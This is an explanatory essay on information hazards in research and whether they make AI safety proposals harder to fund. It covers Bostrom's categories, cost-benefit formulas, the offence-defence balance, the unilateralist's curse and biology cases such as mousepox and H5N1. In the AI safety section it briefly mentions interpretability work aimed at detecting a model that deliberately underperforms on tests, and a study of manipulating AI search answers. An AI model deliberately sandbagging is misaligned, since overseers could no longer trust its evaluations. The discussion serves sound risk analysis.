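# Information hazards in research, and whether they make AI safety harder to fund than other fields

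## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Research creates such risks more readily than most activities because researchers look for new knowledge and usually publish it. Funders normally ask whether a proposal is sound, whether the team can carry it out, and whether the answer would be worth having. A proposal can meet all three criteria and still produce results that do harm once other people know them. For example, a finding about what lets a virus spread between mammals may help people watch for the next pandemic, but it may also help someone start one. Funders in biology have dealt with such proposals for years. Funders of AI safety, research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now face them too. It is an open question whether information hazards make choosing among proposals harder for them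 than for funders in other fields.

### The definition and its parts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave "information hazard" its standard meaning, which is the risk created when true information spreads, or could spread, and either does harm itself or helps someone else do harm. The definition is broad enough to include film spoilers. Bostrom aimed to catalogue possible harms, and he left open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

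The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes, which do harm in more familiar ways. This condition is hard to apply because the people who must decide about a result often don't know yet whether it is true. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld the genetic sequence so as not to help anyone make it. Other laboratories later examined the organism and, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), contradicted the finding about the antitoxins. On a strict reading, the claim that prompted the precaution was never an information hazard, but nobody could have known that in 2013. A funder knows even less, because it has to judge a proposal before there is a result. A workable test is probably whether the information would do harm if it turned out to be true and got out.

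An unpublished result can still be an information hazard, because it may leak or somebody may publish it later. The danger depends on who learns a finding as well as on its content. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same biological finding can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in the hands of a terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to use it.

Finally, an information hazard is a risk of harm, and the harm may never happen. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The post suggests a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases where someone thinks a risk is worth bearing in mind but has no specific reason to expect one. Without that distinction, the term would cover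 all of biology and stop being useful. The post also corrects the common mistake of reserving "information hazard" for knowledge that hurts the person who has it, since the cases that worry funders mostly hurt other people.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and the forms that matter most in research include data, ideas and templates. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea that fission could drive a bomb to work out the rest, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible makes imitation even more likely. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as the way a laboratory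 organises its work, which a rival can imitate without reading the laboratory's papers.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially effective way to do harm, even one that anybody could already look up. Bostrom argues that an adversary must find the effective methods among an enormous number of possible ones. Public information is scattered and mostly useless to him, so a paper or news story that picks out the few promising items saves him much of the search, even though it adds no new facts about them.

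In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) wrote that when a team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, specialists learned little about what was feasible, since others had already built far larger genomes. Most people would never have connected those genomes to dangerous viruses on their own, but they could learn of the connection from the news coverage. Esvelt thought that even citing hazardous material that is already public adds to the problem, so he left the references out of one paragraph of his article and told readers the omission was deliberate.

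The fact that an idea is already in the literature is therefore a weaker defence of a project than it seems. But Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt will conclude that the idea is valuable. A funder who publicly refuses a grant to prevent an attention hazard could end up creating it.

### What the term does not cover

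Information hazards differ from dual-use research, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, includes both deliberate misuse and unintended harm. The term also covers materials and equipment as well as knowledge. An information hazard is narrower in that the danger must come from someone learning something, but wider in that it need not involve research, since a leaked address can endanger a person. Dual use is also too common to be a very useful filter. Lewis and colleagues observe that even an explanation of how a common medicine works could in principle help someone with bad intentions.

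Laboratory accidents are also distinct from information hazards. An accident releases something physical, such as a virus, and better containment lowers the risk. Esvelt notes that nobody disputes that assembling horsepox was physically harmless; he worried about what people learned from it. One experiment can carry both risks, but a laboratory safety inspection will catch only the risk of an accident.

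Misinformation falls outside the definition because it is false. Trade secrets are harder to separate, since Bostrom's catalogue includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival obtains a firm's knowledge. The firm then loses an advantage, but the public may well gain. A funder who acts for the public therefore has little reason to protect a firm's lead for its own sake. The funder also has some reason to be suspicious when a firm withholds a document as dangerous, because the document can also be commercially valuable, and the firm can cite the danger to protect that value. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises this worry about AI research, where an exception for hazardous results could become "a cover for selective opacity".

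### A warning, and a dead end

A warning published to help people guard against a danger can give an attacker the idea, and this has probably happened. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group "only became aware of" biological and chemical weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing its concern. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message. It is one man's account of his own motives, so it can't show that the group would otherwise have stayed ignorant. Lewis and colleagues give an older example, in which Japan inferred from Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and began its own programme.

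Such warnings fit the definition because they were true, they spread, and they helped someone who meant harm. They may still have been worth giving. The term "information hazard" means that information carries a risk, and leaves open whether to publish it. Some recent AI papers were published even though they describe their own findings as information hazards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI language models let people with little training in biology match or beat experts on certain computer-based tasks. The paper calls this finding an attention hazard but argues that hiding it would leave governments unprepared, and it omits the operational detail. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how outsiders can manipulate the answers of AI search tools, similarly argues that its measurements help defenders more than attackers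 because firms already sell such manipulation. It withholds the tools that would make manipulation easier.

Both defences come from people with an interest in publishing, and neither paper measures what an attacker would learn from it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the institutes that governments have set up to test AI, notes that even an estimate of the risk of a specific misuse could give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorised access to the model.

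A negative result can be hazardous even though it reports a failure, because it shows everyone else which path to drop. Suppose a group has to find the one workable route among ten, with no clue where to start. Trying n routes in random order takes (n + 1)/2 tries on average, so ten routes take 5.5. If a published result rules out three of the ten, the average falls to 4. An attention hazard shortens the search in the same way. If an article warning of the danger correctly places it in a particular three routes, the average falls to 2.

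Whether sharing a dead end causes harm depends on who is searching, and for what. If the rival is another drug company, one firm loses its lead and patients get a medicine sooner. If the search is for a weapon, the harm falls on people who had no part in the contest. Lewis and colleagues propose that the pieces of a puzzle that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous, and that information becomes more dangerous when it can substitute for resources an attacker lacks. By that test, a failure that anyone could reproduce in a week gives an attacker almost nothing, while one that took years and a large budget saves them that time and money. How much of the harm would have happened anyway is a counterfactual question that needs separate treatment.

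### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research covers several kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes technical alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model. The questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) include whether such methods can reveal a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, and how the field can communicate its results with the least risk of misuse. Evaluations measure what a system can do and what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the capabilities that evaluators need to draw out, including knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear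 attacks, so a good evaluation may produce information that one would hesitate to publish. Governance research deals with the laws, standards and institutions around AI.

Foundations pay for much of the AI safety work done outside AI companies. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy next, with about $250 million and $200 million expected in 2026, but warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. Governments also fund this work, often jointly with others. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more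 than 800 applications, with £27 million from public bodies, charities and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. None of these figures include what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. The categories of funder also overlap, since the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### Where someone can act

The International Science Council, describing WHO's guidance for the life sciences, lists scientists, research institutions, funding bodies, publishers and editors among those with a role. They act at different stages, and the earliest decision is which topic to study. Bostrom noted that one can respond to a hazard by investing less in discovering certain things. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) accepts that some research, such as some work on biological weapons, is too hazardous to do at all, but argues that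 research on whether AI systems could be conscious is not.

At the next stage, the grant application, someone other than the researcher looks at the plan while it is still easy to change. This matters because many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). Esvelt proposed using existing grant reviews to examine the riskiest virology plans in confidence, before any experiment.

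Researchers can often use a safer method and still get most of the answer. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task, compared with a baseline such as internet search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers who study weapons risks often use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. This leaves some doubt about how closely the stand-ins resemble the real tasks.

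When deciding whether to publish, authors can also choose to release the finding but withhold the method. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would have a committee make each such decision, with at least one independent safety reviewer and one outside expert, and the publication would name them. The last decision is who gets access after publication. Under managed access, only vetted people receive the sensitive part, on conditions. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who looks at particular information, and *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* would keep the full technical details of a system believed to be conscious from the general public. Access can be managed only for information that has been withheld, so authors who publish everything have already given everyone access.

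## Weighing the harm and the benefit of a result

Some of the harm that follows a publication would have happened anyway. Counterfactual harm is the harm that would not have occurred without the publication or grant. If two laboratories are a year apart on the same finding, the first to publish gives everyone, including people who mean harm, one extra year with it. Benefits should be counted the same way, since the second laboratory would have delivered those too. To compare harm and benefit, a funder has to estimate how much later the result would otherwise have appeared and what people would do with it in the meantime.

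### The value of the time gained

A simple version of the calculation is:

V = B × T − m × H × min(T, D)

V is the net value of publishing. T is the number of years by which publication brings the result forward. B is the benefit from having the result for one year, and m is the chance that somebody misuses it in any one year. H is the harm if they do, in the same units as B. D is the number of years until a defence makes the misuse harmless. The formula uses min(T, D), the smaller of T and D, because the extra harm ends when the defence arrives. This version assumes that publishing doesn't affect when the defence arrives, and it gives harm in ten years the same weight as harm tomorrow.

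In an example with invented numbers, a finding brings 2 units of benefit a year. Misuse would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 4 units a year until a defence is ready in three years. If another team would publish the same finding in two years, publishing now yields 4 units of benefit and 8 of expected harm, so V, the benefit minus the harm, is −4. If nobody else would find it for eight years, the benefit rises to 16, but the harm stops at 12 because of the defence, and V is +4. V can also become positive if misuse is less likely. With a 0.1% chance each year and the other team two years behind, the benefit is 4, the expected harm is 2, and V is +2.

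In this example, the finding is safer to publish when nobody else is close to it, but only because the benefits continue for five years after the defence has ended the harm. Without any defence in prospect, gaining eight years would mean a loss of 16 units. If the other team's paper is due next week, V is close to zero whatever the other numbers are.

For a grant, T is how much sooner the result arrives because of the money, which depends on whether somebody else would have paid. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a 1996 amendment that barred US federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, several US states put in money to keep researchers from leaving, and the field continued in America and elsewhere. The amendment surely slowed some projects, but anyone who assumed it prevented all the research it barred from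 federal funding would have badly overestimated T.

T is also hard to estimate in hindsight. Mendel's laws of inheritance went unnoticed for decades until several other scientists rediscovered them. A commenter in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that Mendel's work had much counterfactual impact, even though he was so far ahead. T was very long, but B was almost nothing because hardly anyone used the result until others had found it again.

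Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object to part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ignore the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five laboratories each publish because the other four are about to. Each has estimated T correctly, but only because the others reasoned the same way, and together they release something that all five might have preferred to hold back. This objection is strong when the likely rediscoverers are colleagues who could agree on a rule, but much weaker when they are a weapons programme that would ignore one. A reasonable compromise is to measure T up to the first rediscovery by someone who would not follow the rule. A funder can do more about the problem than a single laboratory can, since several of the five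 may be applying to it.

The economist Matt Clancy made a similar calculation for science as a whole while working at Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a parent who can delay all science by one year. Science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses, and from then on everyone faces an added yearly chance d of dying. Bringing that date forward by a year exposes the parent's child to one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2dU, where U is the value of a lifetime. The year of science also makes the grandchild's life better, by a proportion x through higher income and y through longer life. The parent should therefore let science proceed if

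2dU < (x + y)U, or equivalently d < (x + y)/2.

Clancy puts x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, which gives a break-even risk of about 0.2% a year. His preferred, more detailed model gives 0.12%. He estimates the actual risk, d, from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were subject experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a good record of forecasting short-term questions. He infers that d is between 0.002% and 0.04%, well below break-even.

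But this leaves out catastrophes that would end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts of these imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, someone who believes the experts and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare would not want to speed up science at all. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. If forecasts about all of science can differ by a factor of 140, a funder's figure for m on one proposal is probably a rough guess. The calculation is still useful for showing which guess the decision depends on.

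### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The formula above assumes that the defence arrives on a fixed date, but defenders may not be able to start work until the finding is published. Suppose they need three years from the day they read it. People are then exposed to misuse for three years whether the finding is published now or later, in the other team's paper. The expected harm is the same either way, and publishing now gains two years of benefits. If an attacker might find the result privately in the meantime, secrecy is even worse, because it leaves defenders unprepared.

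It matters how much a finding helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the offence–defence balance of knowledge, borrowing a term from the study of war for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A publication helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. A well-funded state laboratory may discover the result for itself, and an amateur may not be able to follow the paper. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who can use the knowledge but could not discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

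Which attackers a paper helps depends on what its authors release. In AI, the central insight most helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it alone. The code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones could rewrite it from the paper. The trained model matters most to people who cannot afford to train one. Authors can therefore give particular attackers less help by withholding some of these parts, though other people may later recreate them.

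For defenders, too, the benefit of a result depends on whether they already knew it and whether they can use it. They also need a solution to exist, enough people to work on it, and a practical way to spread it. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Owners now knew about the weakness, but fixing it meant replacing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering favours attackers more. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country in the 1960s build a bomb, but would not have helped its neighbour build a better shelter. In biology, the benefit to defenders varies, because every attempt at a vaccine has failed for some viruses but not for others.

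When AI researchers argued in 2019 about whether to release models that generate text, many of them borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was a mistake. Software flaws are usually much easier to deal with than the weaknesses AI exploits, since a vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Because AI can imitate people, these weaknesses are often ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

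Detection is only a partial answer. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, so that they could study such articles. They found that once they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of those as well. A system for catching faked voices might need to monitor ordinary phone calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose own AI researchers may well have had the insight already, in which case publication gives them little that is new.

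Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from the general features of AI, without counting cases, and deliberately set aside the benefits of openness unrelated to security. Their argument is strongest for AI that deceives people. It is weaker for AI used to find flaws in software, because vendors can patch those flaws, as in computer security.

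An essay crossposted to the Effective Altruism Forum, The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, disputes the idea that there is a single balance to measure. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, and uses invented countries to show how much this ratio depends on the conflict. An invader might have to outspend a mountainous country three to one to seize half of its land, but only match its spending to seize all of it, because a small population cannot defend everything. Defences can also move a danger elsewhere. When one of the invented countries builds walls to keep out its neighbours, one neighbour becomes freer to use a contagious weapon, which it had avoided for fear that the disease would spread back across the border.

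This criticism applies mainly to rival states, where either side might attack first. The essay accepts that treating the rest of society as the defender makes sense for a threat such as a lone bioterrorist. The lesson for funders is to specify which attacker a proposal might help before estimating whether it would.

### Choosing which knowledge comes first

A funder that cannot prevent a dangerous discovery may still influence what people know by the time it is made. Sandberg begins from Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If that is right, refusing a grant would only postpone a dangerous technology. But the order in which technologies arrive could still make an enormous difference. Sandberg points out that little prevented people from inventing vaccines before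 they began long sea voyages, and that doing so could have averted massive epidemics in the Americas.

Differential technology development is the principle of timing technologies so that those that reduce a risk arrive before those that create it. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that a funder might speed up. A safety technology makes a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power station. A defensive technology protects people from the risky technology, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job as the risky technology with less danger.

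The invented example shows how this changes the ranking of projects. With the other team two years behind and a 0.4% yearly chance of misuse, publication was worth −4. If the funder first pays for work that makes the defence ready in six months instead of three years, the expected harm falls from 8 to 2, and publishing the same finding is worth +2. A reviewer who scored the two proposals separately would miss the part of the defensive project's value that comes from making the other project safe to publish.

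Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (their new name for the principle), say it can be used only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can change when it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible, and that philanthropic funders are among those who could apply the principle. An earlier version of the work, *Differential technology development* (2022), states that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. A funder should therefore not give up on a defence just because the technology has already spread.

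The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell which projects are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has immunised his own side. Nielsen also notes that Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence as risk-reducing technologies in 2002, and that many people would now say they increase risk. He finds that well-informed people often think it is obvious which technologies are protective, but disagree about which ones they are.

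This is a serious problem for funders, because applicants benefit from calling their work "defensive". Nielsen recommends regular independent assessments from varied sources. He accepts that the label is fairly clear for some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials. It is least reliable for the long-run effects of new technologies, which the principle is supposed to help with. The same difficulty arises in AI when safety research also makes systems more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover.

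### Waiting, and what secrecy costs

A researcher can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a released one. Waiting therefore has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose that in the invented example the yearly chance of misuse is equally likely to be 0.4% or 0.1%, and the other team is again two years behind. Publishing today is worth −4 in the bad case and +2 in the good one, an average of −1. Suppose also that a year of study would show which case is true. In the bad case the researcher withholds the result and V is 0. In the good case she publishes one year ahead of the other team, which is worth 2 − 1 = +1. Waiting is therefore worth +0.5 on average, compared with −1 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing.

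The delay loses some benefit, since in the good case she could have had +2. It is worthwhile only because she learns something during the year; otherwise she would face the same gamble with less time left. Waiting can also help if the defence arrives in the meantime. Clancy makes this point about grants, imagining that advances in AI might bring protection against engineered viruses before anyone could build them. A philanthropist who had not accelerated the science would then have prevented the harm altogether, rather than only delaying it.

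Secrets do not last, however, which limits what waiting can achieve. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Clancy replies that a few years could still be valuable if AI is about to transform society. Bostrom suggests that in military research, knowledge may leak faster the further one side gets ahead, and that it may be impossible to stay more than about one generation of weapons in front. A country that is already well ahead may therefore speed up its rivals by speeding up its own research. By the same reasoning, a promise to keep results confidential is a weak argument for funding dangerous work that nobody else is close to doing. Postponing the work, or first funding a stage that is harmless whatever it finds, preserves the option better than keeping a finished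 result secret.

Secrecy also does harm while it lasts, partly because it leads to duplicated work. If a group hides its failures, other well-meaning groups will repeat them. Publishing a failed approach saves a vaccine developer as much time as it saves an attacker. When the experiment is physically dangerous, each repetition also adds to the risk of an accident.

Withholding results also lets errors last longer, because fewer people can check the work. If no other laboratory had been able to examine the botulinum organism, doctors and governments might have kept preparing for a threat that did not exist. Openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, which Shevlane and Dafoe note is necessary for holding AI laboratories accountable for the safety of their projects.

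Secrecy can slow defence and ordinary progress for years. Since the 1930s the US government has kept some patents secret for national security. Sandberg reports that this kept inventions out of the public domain but also reduced later invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted the secrecy orders. Researchers also tend to obey restrictions that a determined attacker ignores, because they generally work in the open and want grants and recognition. Sandberg observes that drug prohibition drastically cut scientific research on the drugs while criminals went on inventing new ones. A funder who insists on secrecy should therefore expect to lose some of B and to lengthen D, and should count both losses in the calculation.

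### One proposal, several funders

Even careful funders with good motives can, as a group, fund too many harmful projects. If a team needs only one of them to agree, the most optimistic funder decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and modelled it. In their model, N people can each carry out an act whose true value is v. Nobody knows v, so each person makes an independent estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The probability that at least one of them acts is

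P = 1 − F(−v)^N

where F(−v) is the probability that one person's error is too small to push the estimate above zero.

Suppose the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single decider wrongly acts only when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, so the probability of correctly refraining is about 0.84. The probability that five deciders all refrain is 0.84^5, or about 0.42, so there is a 58% chance that at least one acts. With ten deciders, the chance is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased. The group goes wrong because its highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

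Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

If the five deciders are funders who receive the same proposal, each would wrongly fund it 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one would do so is 58% if their errors are independent. The team can apply to all five, and the fifth may never hear that the other four refused. Real funders share advisers and read the same literature, so their errors are partly alike and the true chance would be below 58%. It would fall to 16% if they all made exactly the same errors.

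Having several funders is also very good for good proposals, since a project that one funder misjudges can go to the next. The same assumptions give the chance of each mistake under different rules, for a harmful project worth −1 and a good one worth +1:

| Rule for funding | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder decides | 16% | 16% |
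| Any one of five can fund it | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| At least three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |

The third row shows the main objection to deferring to the most cautious funder. Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, so that the most pessimistic estimate decides and most good projects fail. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same problem in reverse. Under their "principle of conformity", people should become less likely to act alone or to block alone, by whatever amount would cancel the group's error.

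Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to stop one person's overestimate from setting a harmful project in motion. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning. This may not settle the disagreement, and when the proposal itself contains an information hazard, every additional reader adds to the risk. Someone who can't consult the others can instead lower his own estimate by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Under particular assumptions about how good projects usually are, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two deciders should act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. With four deciders, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody acts on a project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the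 time. Funders rarely have such precise estimates, but they can ask for a stronger case when they suspect that others have already said no.

The remaining approach is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, either by following existing rules or by majority vote. In the table, a majority makes each kind of mistake only 3% of the time. However, it is hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot carry out an act because they judged it harmful long ago and never developed the means. Similarly, a funder that left a field because it seemed too dangerous no longer receives proposals, so a vote among the funders that stayed will lean towards approval. The people whom a project might harm also have no vote by default.

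A broader objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most officials with the same access would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority. They suspect that scientists now defer much less, since prizes and reputations go to those who are first and original.

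Whether this holds for a particular set of funders is an empirical question. If they already turn down anything that looks controversial, asking them to defer to each other would make things worse. The case for deference is stronger for publication than for grants, because nobody can take back a published result, whereas a team that is refused a grant can revise its plan and apply again.

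## Disputed findings in biology and what came of them

The best-known disputes over information hazards in biology were about whether to publish the results of experiments that had already been funded and carried out. The decisions to fund those experiments usually got much less attention.

### Mousepox and the 1918 virus

The mousepox experiment began as pest control at a government-sponsored centre in Australia, which hoped to spread a virus that would make wild mice infertile. Some mice had inherited resistance to such viruses. Bob Seamark (2001), the centre's head, explained in *Cutting edge* that his researchers were looking for a way round this resistance when they made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. Ordinary vaccines did not protect the mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the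 human vaccine.

Two committees had reviewed the proposal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the researchers had said that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely. Ronald Jackson, one of the researchers, recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution later called the result predictable and thought nobody should have attempted the work. If that group was right, a reviewer who asked about misuse as well as containment could have caught the problem before there were results to publish.

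Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal biosecurity?*, write that the team published without first evaluating the risks. That seems too harsh, because the researchers consulted colleagues, two leading smallpox experts and, according to the news article *Killer virus*, Australia's Department of Defence. The government had no objection because the work had not broken the treaty on biological weapons, but an experiment can comply with the treaty and still produce a paper that helps an attacker. A better reason for publishing was that another laboratory might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Lewis and colleagues say this reason weighed heavily with the government.

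The centre chose what Seamark called "total disclosure", running a publicity campaign as well as publishing a paper. Jackson pointed out that four earlier papers had described related effects in another poxvirus, and the journal expected no trouble. Then *New Scientist* ran a story linking the result to biological weapons, which Jackson thought sensational. The vaccine's failure was a new finding, but the attention probably created much of the added hazard. The Federation of American Scientists records that Australia's national science agency ended the pest-control research before it was complete because security worries had overshadowed its purpose. Some experts, however, credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and prompting work on drugs.

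In 2005, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rebuilt the influenza virus that killed as many as 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Public money paid for the work. CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* lists CDC itself, the Department of Agriculture, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a military pathology institute as backers. In *Nature*, the journalist Andreas von Bubnoff reported that critics feared the work might trigger a pandemic.

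CDC answered that the paper gave terrorists no blueprint, and noted that the technique was already in wide use. This isn't very reassuring, because if many laboratories know the technique, the part an attacker lacks is the virus's genetic sequence, which the researchers also published. CDC's better argument was that some people still had partial immunity to the virus, two existing drugs worked against similar viruses, and the current flu vaccine gave mice some protection.

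*Science*, which published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, had already consulted senior health officials when the US health secretary insisted on one more review. It went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that others could misuse. CDC's *Researchers Reconstruct 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus; Effort Designed to Advance Preparedness* (2005) reports that the board unanimously favoured publication. Its opinion may not have mattered much, since the editor of *Science* maintained that he could and would publish whatever the board decided. The government added the rebuilt virus to its list of agents that only registered laboratories may hold, but anyone could read the sequence.

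### The board's reversal on bird flu

Six years later the same board faced a harder case. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. NIH had funded both teams. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person. People feared the papers would help someone make a version that did. Fouchier added to the alarm by calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* repeats.

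In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish only if the authors removed the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports the board's main reason, that the benefits for treatments, vaccines and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. Authorised researchers would still have received the full details under the plan, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified, and NIH had already funded the research without arranging one.

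The board reversed itself in March 2012. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board voted unanimously for full publication of an updated version of one paper and by 12 to 6 for a revised version of the other. The board explained that the new versions did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that it had seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Funders cannot count on a panel of experts to settle such a question, since a third of the members voted against the second paper after reading the same manuscripts and hearing the same evidence as the rest.

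Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, think the original decision rested on a poor inquiry. The board interviewed the lead authors and influenza experts but not the people who had done the laboratory work, and important details about the experiment's difficulty emerged only during the public row. Smith and Kamradt-Scott add that the board could be accused of conflicts of interest. The Dutch government required Fouchier's team to obtain an export licence before publishing, under rules written to stop the spread of weapons.

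Both papers came out in 2012. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused them, but they clearly affected research. Flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. Epstein describes a series of US policies that began that March and led to a broader one in 2024, which came before the funding policy of 2026. He notes that the first policy would have caught the H5N1 work at the proposal stage. In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research because of accidents at its own laboratories. Imperiale and Casadevall observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate had by then largely moved from misuse to laboratory safety.

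When Fouchier published a follow-up in 2014, he said in the acknowledgments that NIH had not funded it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye take this as a sign that researchers may avoid a funder that might block their papers. One acknowledgment is weak evidence, but researchers do have that incentive, and a strict funder may lose influence over the projects it worries about most.

### Horsepox and private money

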